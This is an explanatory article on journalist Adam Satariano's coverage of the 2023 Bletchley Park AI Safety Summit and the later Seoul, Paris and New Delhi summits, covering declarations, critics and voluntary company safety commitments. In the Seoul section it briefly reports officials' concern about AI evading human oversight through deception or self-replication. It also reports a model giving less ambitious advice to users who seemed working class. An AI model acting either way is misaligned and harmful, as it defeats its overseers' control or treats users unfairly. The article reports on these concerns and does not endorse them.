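# Adam Satariano's reporting on the Bletchley Park AI summit and international AI safety diplomacy

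## Satariano's work and the AI summits

Adam Satariano, a technology correspondent for The New York Times, covers digital policy from London. In November 2023 he and a colleague, Megan Specia, reported on the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened it at Bletchley Park, the country estate north of London where Alan Turing helped break the Enigma code during the Second World War. Governments have held three more summits in the series, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Since the Bletchley summit, Satariano has written, mostly with co-authors, about the countries that compete to build AI and the ones that cannot afford to.

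The directory entries Lawfare's *Adam Satariano* and Prowly's *Adam Satariano* list him as a digital policy reporter in the Times's London bureau. The Japan Times' *Adam Satariano* includes reprints going back to 2009, when he was writing about the price of the PlayStation 3. Much of his work is about governments trying to make technology companies obey rules, including a $600 million fine on TikTok for sending European users' data to China, the first penalties on Apple and Meta under the European Union's digital competition law, and a possible fine of more than $1 billion on X. His experience covering enforcement may be why Satariano and Specia noted early in *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm* that the summit's declaration set no specific policy goals.

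### Why governments turned to AI risk

The European Union had already proposed a law on AI, the EU AI Act, in April 2021, before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The draft law classified AI by its use, such as hiring, school admissions or policing, but ChatGPT could answer almost any written request and had no fixed use. According to The New York Times' *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.’s Harms* (2023), the draft did not mention the type of AI behind the chatbot, and lawmakers in Brussels hurried to fill the gap. In Washington, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had for years given tutorials to a handful of congressional aides, but after ChatGPT's release, lawmakers packed the room.

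People who built the technology added to the alarm on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of executives and scientists signed a 22-word statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023) reported. The signatories didn't explain how AI might cause extinction or how likely that was, so their statement gave ministers no guidance on what to do, but it made it awkward for governments to have no position.

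Satariano and Specia attributed the scramble to models that were advancing in "powerful and unpredictable ways", and the unpredictability probably mattered more than the power. Regulators had no list of known faults to check these models against, as they do for cars. Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, told the Times that even the models' creators did not know what the models would be able to do.

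### What Sunak wanted from a summit

Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI. About two weeks before the meeting, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) described a draft communiqué circulating among the guests. The British wanted every country to accept in writing that the most dangerous AI capabilities could cause catastrophic harm, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also proposed follow-up meetings every six months and a panel of academics, nominated by the attending countries, to write an annual summary of existing research on AI safety. The plan was for a standing process founded by Britain that required no country to pass a law.

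Britain was in no hurry to pass an AI law in 2023. The Times reported that December that Britain considered its existing laws adequate for regulating AI, while the EU was in the last days of negotiating its own statute. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, an assessment for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill could see why a post-Brexit government would want to show it could offer a flexible alternative to the EU's rules. But Gill thought the offer would carry less weight from outside the larger trading bloc, and that Britain had little chance of leading any regime that included both the United States and China.

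Sunak's reasoning helps explain why he warned of catastrophe but declined to legislate. In a speech on 26 October, which Gill quotes, the prime minister said the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in the technology that would permanently deny people its benefits. On that view, growth depends on safety, and a country that hopes to host the industry has good reason to appear serious about danger without scaring companies away with new rules. His argument about trust does not establish whether existing law was adequate.

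Leadership also meant including China. Satariano and Specia reported that Sunak defended the invitation against China hawks by saying that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. The venue helped Britain make its case. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, attended all four summits and discussed them in a podcast, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026). He said the British could point to Turing, who had imagined thinking machines, and to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.

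### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's briefing, defines it similarly, as highly capable models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced ones. The definition is relative, so a system can drop out of the category without changing when a company releases a better one. One frontier model from 2026 is Mythos, the subject of the Miami Herald's *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*. Anthropic announced it that April and at first kept it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

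Frontier risk is severe harm that such systems might cause. For example, a British government report in October 2023 warned that they could help people design biological or chemical weapons. The term also covers loss of human control over an AI system. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, treats this as a prominent scenario.

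Present harm is damage that AI already causes. Satariano reported a case in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, in which accounts promoting China's interests spread videos of people who did not exist. The Japan Times listing calls this the first known use of deepfake video in a state-aligned information campaign. The two categories are less distinct than those arguing about them suggest. The British report that mentioned chemical weapons also listed disinformation campaigns among the dangers of advanced AI, so the same kind of damage can belong to either category, depending on how capable the system is and whether the harm has happened yet.

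A voluntary commitment is a promise by a company or government that no law or treaty enforces. At Seoul, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to shut down their most advanced systems if they could not contain the most extreme risks, according to Butler Eagle's *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit*. A company that broke the promise would damage its reputation but would not be fined for that alone.

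### The four summits

In their Bletchley coverage, Satariano and Specia named South Korea and France as the next hosts. The official British summary, AI Security Institute's *First AI Safety Summit*, is one sentence long, and its only practical point is testing. The Paris summit, the third in the series, drew more participants but less agreement. Its statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, counts participants from over 100 countries, but CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* records only 61 countries and regional blocs as signatories. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had founded the series. Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) treats it as a decisive turn from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits.

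| Date | Place and host | Official name | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park; Britain | AI Safety Summit | Leaders and companies agreed that advanced AI carries significant risks and that testing matters | AI Security Institute |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, with most meetings online; South Korea and Britain | AI Seoul Summit | Leading companies made new voluntary commitments on safety | Freshfields |
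| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris; France | AI Action Summit | 61 countries and blocs signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | CSIS |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi; India | AI Impact Summit | Over 80 countries signed the New Delhi Declaration | Singh and Cuéllar |

Geneva is the next host, according to Singh and Cuéllar.

### Satariano's articles on AI diplomacy

Satariano's byline is confirmed on a report from Bletchley Park, but no article by him is known from the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits. Nor is he known to have written about the AI work of the Group of 7, the club of rich democracies that issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI in October 2023. The evidence that he wrote nothing is weaker for some meetings than for others. The Japan Times list, for instance, includes only articles that newspaper chose to reprint, and its latest entry dates from December 2024, before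 the Paris and New Delhi summits.

After Bletchley, Satariano wrote mostly about the competition over AI outside the summits. Two articles deal with computing power, the specialised chips and data centres needed to build and run advanced AI. For the earlier one, which the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025, Satariano and Paul Mozur drew on a survey by Oxford University researchers. The researchers used the customer websites of nine large cloud companies to identify where each had AI computing hubs at the end of 2024. They found hubs in only 32 countries. American firms operated 87 hubs, Chinese firms 39 and European firms six, so American and Chinese companies together ran about 95% of the sample. The EU's total is much higher if one counts hubs by location, but foreign companies own many of those hubs.

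Satariano and Mozur interpreted the map as showing political dependence. Kenya is their strongest example. Its president, William Ruto, went to Washington for a state dinner in 2024, and several months later the United States left Kenya off the list of countries with open access to advanced chips. Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, a body that coordinates digital policy across the continent, told the reporters that Africa would make a deal with whoever could supply the chips. The article is relevant to the AI summits, though they are not its subject, because most governments that sign a declaration on frontier AI have no frontier AI to restrain, so signing commits them to little.

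In the summer of 2026 Satariano, Mozur and colleagues returned to the subject, using chips rather than hubs as the measure. They cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that American companies controlled about 80% of the computing power behind AI, and that Google alone had four times as many AI chips as all of China's companies together. The Oxford survey counted different things, so the two can't be compared to tell whether the gap has grown. The estimates give context for a remark by Xi Jinping, China's president, that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", which the reporters set beside Beijing's own programme of chips and data centres.

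| Date | Article | Co-authors | Evidence for the byline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause ‘Catastrophic’ Harm* | Megan Specia | Both names on the San Juan Daily Star reprint |
| 6 December 2023 | *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.’s Harms* | Unconfirmed | None: the archived text has no byline |
| 14 April 2024 (reprint) | *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ sets sights on tech giants in U.S.*, on the French company Mistral | None listed | The Japan Times author page |
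| 2 May 2024 (reprint) | *‘To the future’: Saudi Arabia spends big to become an AI superpower* | None listed | The Japan Times author page |
| Mid-2025 | Article on the global divide in computing power | Paul Mozur | Both names on the NZ Herald reprint |
| 22 April 2026 | *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms* | Paul Mozur | A photo caption in the Miami Herald credits "Mozur & Satriano" |
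| Summer 2026 | Article on the data-centre boom | Paul Mozur, Jacqueline Gu, Cade Metz | All four names on the DT Next reprint |

The December 2023 article is the fullest account in the list of why governments failed to agree on rules, and it fits Satariano's beat. But it has no byline, so its judgements can be attributed only to the Times, not to him. The caption on the Mythos article misspells his name, but it is clear enough to leave little doubt that he wrote the article.

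### Reading judgement in a news report

These articles are news reports, not opinion columns. After the summit, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk live on Musk's social media platform. Gill, in an opinion column, called the conversation "oddly deferential" and wondered whether it devalued the office of prime minister. Satariano and Specia, writing before the interview took place, called the plan "a surprise move" but didn't say whether it was a good idea.

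A news reporter's judgement still appears in print, but less directly. The best evidence of it is a claim the reporter makes without attributing it to anyone. Satariano and Mozur presented a finding of their own when they wrote that AI was "fracturing the world" between countries with computing power and countries without it. They also chose to quote Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Argentina, near the top of the article, but "We are losing" was his view. Choice of sources is weaker evidence, since a reporter may quote someone precisely because others will disagree. Omissions are weaker still, because writers leave out a great deal that they think is important when time and space are short, and newspapers that buy Times copy often trim it further.

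Headlines are poor evidence of what a reporter thinks, because editors usually write them. On 1 November 2023, The New York Times ran the Bletchley article for a time under a mildly hopeful headline, asking whether world leaders could get AI under control and describing the British summit as a beginning. About two hours later, the paper had changed the headline to *Global Leaders Warn A.I. Could Cause 'Catastrophic' Harm* (2023), as archived versions show. Shared bylines also make it hard to identify one reporter's views. When four people write an article, all four were willing to print each assertion in it, but nobody outside the newsroom can tell which of them wrote it.

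## The report from Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first version of Satariano and Specia's article went online before the summit opened. *Can Global Leaders Get a Handle on A.I.?* (The New York Times, 2023) described policymakers as still "arriving" and covered Sunak's hopes for the summit, but had no agreement to report. An online archive recorded nine changes to the article, and the first two altered its emphasis.

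About four hours later, the reporters had updated their account to include the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risk that the British government had released and that 28 countries and the European Union endorsed. Satariano and Specia introduced it in the sixth paragraph as a pledge of cooperation and continued dialogue, quoted a passage about working together "in an inclusive manner", and added that it fell short of setting specific policy goals. This version also included remarks from the Chinese and Indian delegates. Analysts who had argued in the earlier version that the summit "could be" heavier on symbolism than substance now argued that it "will be".

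The headline about "catastrophic" harm came two hours after that. The New York Times moved the declaration up to the fourth paragraph, described it as a warning about frontier AI, and used the fifth paragraph to quote its starkest sentence, on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The paper had picked a different sentence from the same declaration. Editors may well have made that choice, so Satariano doesn't deserve all the credit or blame for it.

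It was a defensible choice. Governments promise cooperation in most joint statements, but a shared warning about AI from the United States and China was new. It also suited Sunak, who had pressed for such a warning before the summit.

In the same revision, the paper cut two points about China that had appeared in the second version. One was that China had been "largely absent from many international discussions about governance", and the other was that Sunak thought inviting it might not have been easy but was right. Little beyond punctuation changed between the third version and the sixth.

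### What the countries signed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, uses the word "catastrophic" once. The signatories begin with AI systems already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and acknowledge significant risks there. They call issues including fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection "critically important" and affirm the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them.

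The signatories then say that frontier AI could be dangerous because people misuse it on purpose or because it fails to act as humans intend. They worry most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, along with the possibility that frontier AI will amplify disinformation. They say the matter is urgent partly because nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict.

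The signatories welcome other international bodies' work on bias and privacy but propose little more. Their agenda for frontier risk is to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop policies in each country, though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They also promise to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They say that companies building the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but they only "encourage" those companies to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

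The declaration's closest thing to a deadline is the hope of meeting again in 2024. Satariano and Specia were therefore right about the missing policy goals, and the drafting history supports them. Fortune (2023) quoted an October draft that called for "clear evaluation metrics" for AI models. The final text calls only for "appropriate" metrics, which leaves each government to decide which metrics are appropriate.

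Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the declaration's vagueness to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that the organisers had wanted to find some common ground with China and had to keep the declaration "relatively high-level". He agreed that it created no formal obligations.

### Absent leaders and a Chinese vice minister

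Later in the article, Satariano and Specia noted that President Biden, President Macron of France and Chancellor Scholz of Germany were all absent, and cited unnamed analysts who expected symbolism from the summit. They then described the rules that governments were making separately. Biden had just ordered AI companies to assess national security risks before releasing their technology, the EU AI Act was perhaps weeks from completion, and China was restricting AI in ways that included censoring chatbots. Britain thought its existing laws sufficient for now. The order of the paragraphs leaves the impression that binding rules were coming from everywhere except the summit, though the reporters never wrote that. The San Juan Daily Star's reprint stops just before the passage on the absent leaders, so it leaves out this whole part of the article.

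Other observers were kinder. Meyer (2023) covered the first day for Fortune in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*. Cuéllar (2023), who attended, conceded that the British hadn't come close to solving every policy problem but called the result a "major diplomatic breakthrough". Clifford told MPs that, in the summer, the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. If so, symbolism was a large part of the aim, and the two sides disagreed mainly about how much that mattered.

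The strongest evidence for Cuéllar's view was China's signature. Satariano and Specia quoted Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, just before Sunak's defence of the invitation. Wu said Beijing was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication" about AI safety and was developing its own initiative on AI governance. He called the technology uncertain and unexplainable. The reporters added no comment and mentioned the censored chatbots only several paragraphs later. Clifford connected the two subjects more directly when he told the committee that Chinese rules on AI were much stricter than Western ones, partly because a country without free speech has to restrict its models more tightly.

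Wu signed the declaration on the Wednesday. Accounts conflict on what China did on the Thursday. A Reuters report carried by Rappler said China was not present and did not join an agreement on testing AI models before release. Newsday's *Harris and Sunak due to discuss cutting-edge AI risks at UK summit* (2023) also reported that China missed the second day. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee there had been two sets of meetings. Sunak chaired one, on security and testing, for "like-minded" countries only. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired the other for ministers from all 28 countries. Clifford said China took part in Donelan's meetings and backed their main product, a plan for an international report on the science of AI.

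All three accounts report that China was not part of the testing agreement, which was the more practical half of the summit. Clifford denied that this was due to any disagreement. He said a joint testing regime made little sense because Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's customers. But he also mentioned aligned values and long-standing security cooperation, which are political reasons. By inviting China, the organisers got its signature on a statement of concern, and they had never aimed for more than that.

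Satariano and Specia observed that a few countries, above all the United States, develop the leading AI systems. They quoted India's delegate, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a technology minister, who wanted policy to come from a "coalition of nations" rather than from one or two. He also warned that innovation had already got ahead of regulation once, on social media, and had led to "toxicity and misinformation and weaponization". Clifford later listed much the same concern among the questions the summit left open, speaking of "AI takers and AI makers" and asking where the global south fitted in. Satariano returned to that division in his later articles on computing power.

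### Frontier risk or present harm

Many people who followed the summit thought it focused on the wrong dangers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that objections began within hours of the government publishing the meeting's scope. The early critics included Allan Nixon, a former adviser to the prime minister, and Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University.

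On Monday 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and activists sent Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reproduces most of it. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and its American counterpart, the AFL-CIO. They objected that civil society's place on the guest list was "selective and limited" and that the agenda was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, as employers fired workers by algorithm, lenders profiled applicants by postcode, and police forces used discredited methods to predict crime.

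The signatories also argued that the companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules for those systems. If governments worry mainly about what the next generation of models might do, the people building those models become the indispensable experts, while someone who has lost a job or a loan to an existing system has no comparable claim to be heard. The signatories argued that dealing with today's harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss.

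On the morning of the summit, Damini Satija, who ran Amnesty International UK's work on algorithmic accountability, noted that Sunak had just praised AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters. She said he had ignored research showing that such systems are discriminatory and often misused.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from a dozen of the participants, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which study AI's effects on society. In a joint statement on 1 November, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), they asked governments first to enforce the laws that already applied to AI, then to require independent testing, establish legal liability when systems cause harm, and let regulators impose sanctions. They argued that a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security was enough to justify acting at once. They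 also admitted that they were "a limited few" who could not represent everyone AI affected.

Speaking at the US embassy in London that afternoon, Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, made part of the same case from within a friendly government. According to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence, and called those threats profound. She then asked whether it was not also "existential" for an older man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his health plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison. She also mentioned a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full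 spectrum of AI risk".

Harris's argument uses the word "existential" in two senses. Losing health cover may ruin a person's life, but it does not threaten the survival of the species. Someone could accept all her examples and still think that one summit should concentrate on extinction. Her argument is stronger as a point about priorities, because if governments reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes, they will probably direct their money and staff to catastrophes too.

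The speech also had a diplomatic purpose. In a background note preserved by The American Presidency Project (2023), a White House official listed defining AI safety among the speech's main goals. The next day Harris told reporters at Bletchley that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full range of risks, according to The White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023). Sunak's closest ally was therefore publicly asking him to widen the subject of his summit during the event.

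The organisers had answered some of this in advance. Officials chose two subjects, misuse and loss of control, and wrote in the UK government's published scope, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), that they did not mean "to minimise" misinformation, bias or mass automation. Bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on those issues, and Britain was considering them through its white paper on AI regulation. Officials also wanted only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, later defended Bletchley on similar grounds, as a complement to broader work elsewhere.

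That division of labour makes sense if someone else will actually act. Britain had done little to regulate AI at home. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, came a few days after the summit, and Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) noted that MPs on the technology committee were among those who criticised its lack of AI regulation.

After the summit, Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, gave that committee a different account. Mian said that commentators had "massively oversold" the divide between civil society groups worried about the present and technical organisations worried about existential risk. Clifford said that, contrary to reports, there had been a session on bias and social harms. At that session, officials showed that a model gave less ambitious advice to users whose messages hinted that they were working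 class.

Mian had a point about the groups. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the critical communiqué alongside the Algorithmic Justice League. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK’s AI Safety Summit*, four British academies also asked for attention to both immediate effects and existential risk. But a session on bias is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that bias was best left to other forums. Clifford also told the MPs that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that governments still disagreed about how far bias should count as a safety issue.

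The critics and the organisers disagreed more about enforcement than about which risks exist. Before the summit, Clifford wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* that governments could not let AI companies "mark their own homework". The civil society participants used the same phrase in their communiqué. Clifford's remedy was a team of government testers with access that the companies granted voluntarily. He acknowledged to the committee that a company could in theory withdraw the next day. The civil society participants wanted legally required testing that regulators could enforce, and would have wanted it even if the summit had spent both days on bias.

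### How much of the dispute reached the article

The article includes very little of this. Satariano and Specia mentioned job losses and disinformation alongside national security in a single sentence on AI's dangers. They named the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League as attendees but quoted neither, and did not mention the open letter. Harris appears only as a participant in meetings.

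Some of the gaps are excusable given the timing. Harris began speaking at 1.43 p.m., and the communiqué came out the same day, while the Times was still revising the story. The archive gives the intervals between versions but no clock times, so the third version may have gone up before or after her speech. But the open letter was already two days old, and the reporters left it out while including Sunak's interview with Elon Musk, which he had announced on the same Monday that the letter came out.

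Other newsrooms gave the argument more space. Reuters covered Harris's speech in a separate story, *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023). Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted a civil society representative who praised the testing agreement but feared "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Connected by Data reported that the Financial Times covered the open letter first and that the letter's arguments then appeared across much of the summit coverage, but it had helped organise the letter and so had reason to describe its reception favourably.

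The sixth version of The New York Times article is the last that the archive preserves in full. It has only the opening paragraphs of later versions, so the reporters may have added a critic further down. The San Juan reprint includes no critic, but it is also shorter. No other report by Satariano from that week has come to light. In the complete versions, he and Specia were sceptical about what the summit would achieve but largely accepted its choice of subject. Chandrasekhar's remark about social media comes closest to challenging that choice. The coverage is weak evidence of what Satariano thought about the dispute, since a colleague may have been assigned to cover Harris.

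The Musk interview took place on the Thursday at Lancaster House, a government mansion in London, as a photograph accompanying Henshall (2023) confirms. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) reported that, during the 40-minute conversation, Musk congratulated Sunak on inviting China and said safety commitments would be "pointless" without it. Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*, reported that Musk found regulation irritating but thought having a referee was a good thing.

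Taylor (2023) reported that Musk also predicted a future in which nobody would need a job and everyone would receive a "universal high income". The open letter's signatories had wanted job losses to be among the harms on the agenda. That Monday, Kate Bell of the TUC had complained that working people had no seat at the table, and that it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

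## Seoul and Paris: from safety to investment

Britain and South Korea billed their joint meeting in Seoul in May 2024 as a "mini summit". CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* noted that it drew fewer attendees than Bletchley and slightly less news coverage. Even so, the hosts secured a promise from companies that was more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

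### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced it. The company would assess its models before releasing them, and where appropriate before and during training, and monitor how close they were to a threshold. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

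Newsday (2024) wrote that companies would have to "hit the kill switch", but the promise is less automatic than that. Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, with input from governments "as appropriate". A company could keep every promise and never stop anything if it set its thresholds high enough. The signatories accepted some limits on this discretion by agreeing to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and define the thresholds so that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed one. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that, despite the promise of openness, a company may keep information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. It should still share more with governments.

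According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, and to discuss proposals before the French summit. They said AI could pose severe risks if it were able to help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for instance through deception or self-replication. Shared thresholds would have given governments a standard for judging the ones that companies wrote for themselves. China took part in the talks but did not sign, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' text.

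Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading the international report on AI science that governments had agreed to at Bletchley, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute compared AI with medicines to explain why. A drug company must satisfy a regulator that can keep its product off the market, and that power shapes the standards from the start. AI companies in a voluntary system can "simply decide to walk away". Davies argued that if governments delay acquiring that power over AI, they may end up with rules that industry has largely written. He also complained that trade unions and civil society were still poorly represented.

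Some evidence already supported his point about leverage. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's institute test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to provide access. Separately, critics told The Washington Times (2024) that the summit had not properly addressed the use of AI as a weapon, and Russia did not attend.

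The frameworks were due to be published by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The December 2025 edition lists policies from twelve companies, ten of them among the original sixteen. All sixteen had promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain, but by METR's reading only six had published conditions for halting development.

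| Original signatories | Policy on METR's list | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Naver, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | No |
| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | No | – | – |

Mistral, whose ambitions Satariano had written about a few weeks before Seoul, is one of the six companies missing from the list. These companies may still have published something on safety, since METR may not count every document as a frontier policy. Even so, six out of sixteen is a lot for a promise that was so easy to keep. California has since gone further. Its Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework of this kind. The law goes part of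 the way towards what Davies wanted, but it gives no regulator a veto over new models.

### A wider agenda before Paris

The move away from safety began in Seoul. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), which is separate from the ministers' statement, the leaders of ten countries and the EU put innovation and inclusivity beside safety. Some of Bletchley's critics were pleased. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who had helped publicise the 2023 open letter, told Computer Weekly that the best thing about Seoul was that it considered more known harms and speculated less. CSIS saw some merit in the opposite complaint, that the extra subjects diluted what had made Bletchley unusual.

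French officials had by then told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at their summit. Their government also had doubts about frontier risk. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, Cuéllar's institution, analysed a report by France's official AI commission, which was led by the person organising the summit. The commission largely dismissed the risks as hype and suggested that talk of danger was helping to justify barriers to entry, which would concentrate AI in already dominant, mostly American companies. France had therefore planned a different kind of summit months before Donald Trump was re-elected.

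### Investment and opportunity in Paris

Macron announced €109 billion in planned private investment in French AI at the summit, according to News Minimalist's *Macron calls for simplified regulations to boost Europe's AI competitiveness*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. He hoped that France's nuclear power would attract data centres, which need a lot of electricity. Current AI, a new venture to develop AI in the public interest, was aiming for up to $2.5 billion over five years, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*, less than a fortieth of the planned private investment.

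Macron also promised investors lighter rules, saying "We will simplify". Cyprus Mail's *Paris AI summit draws world leaders and CEOs eager for lighter regulation* (2025) quotes his interviews with regional newspapers, in which he warned of the risk "if Europe gives itself too many rules". European lawmakers had approved the EU AI Act the previous year, and technology companies and some European governments were pressing for lenient enforcement. Brian Chen, policy director of the American research group Data & Society, feared that pressure from the United States and elsewhere would weaken the law's protections.

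JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on 11 February. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, the theme of the first summit. He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard and America to be other countries' preferred partner. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias, and said it would create jobs and never replace human beings. The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* led with his line that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

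Vance set aside the subject of AI safety, which his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had asked governments to define more broadly fifteen months earlier. He also said he had heard that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept that". The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" over the technology. The third party was China, which was expanding AI through state-backed companies.

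### The statement and the two refusals

The summit's formal result was a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada bases the statement on three principles: science, solutions built on open AI models, and policy standards. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists priorities that include avoiding market concentration, improving the future of work, making AI sustainable and coordinating international governance. Safety was in the title of the Bletchley meeting, but here it is one of seven qualities in a priority calling for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

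Counts of the Paris signatories differ slightly, perhaps because governments joined at different times. ThePrint reported 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, CSIS counted 61 signatories, and HCAMag counted 64. Fortune (2025) noted that China was among them. The United States and Britain, which had signed the ministers' text in Seoul without China, did not sign in Paris.

The United States and Britain refused to sign for almost opposite reasons. Vance's speech is the best guide to the American position. The administration wanted other countries to regulate less, so it had little reason to endorse a text about inclusion, sustainability and international governance. Britain objected that the text did too little. Downing Street's spokesman, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, complained of a lack of practical detail, and the government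 also thought the statement weak on national security. This explanation suited a government that wanted good relations with Trump, but it was consistent with Britain's decision the same month to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Paris in The New York Times

Satariano is not known to have written or contributed to any report from Seoul or Paris. The New York Times ran three articles from Paris: one on Macron's pitch, one on Vance's speech and one with five notes on the summit. The judgements in them can be credited to the Times but not to him.

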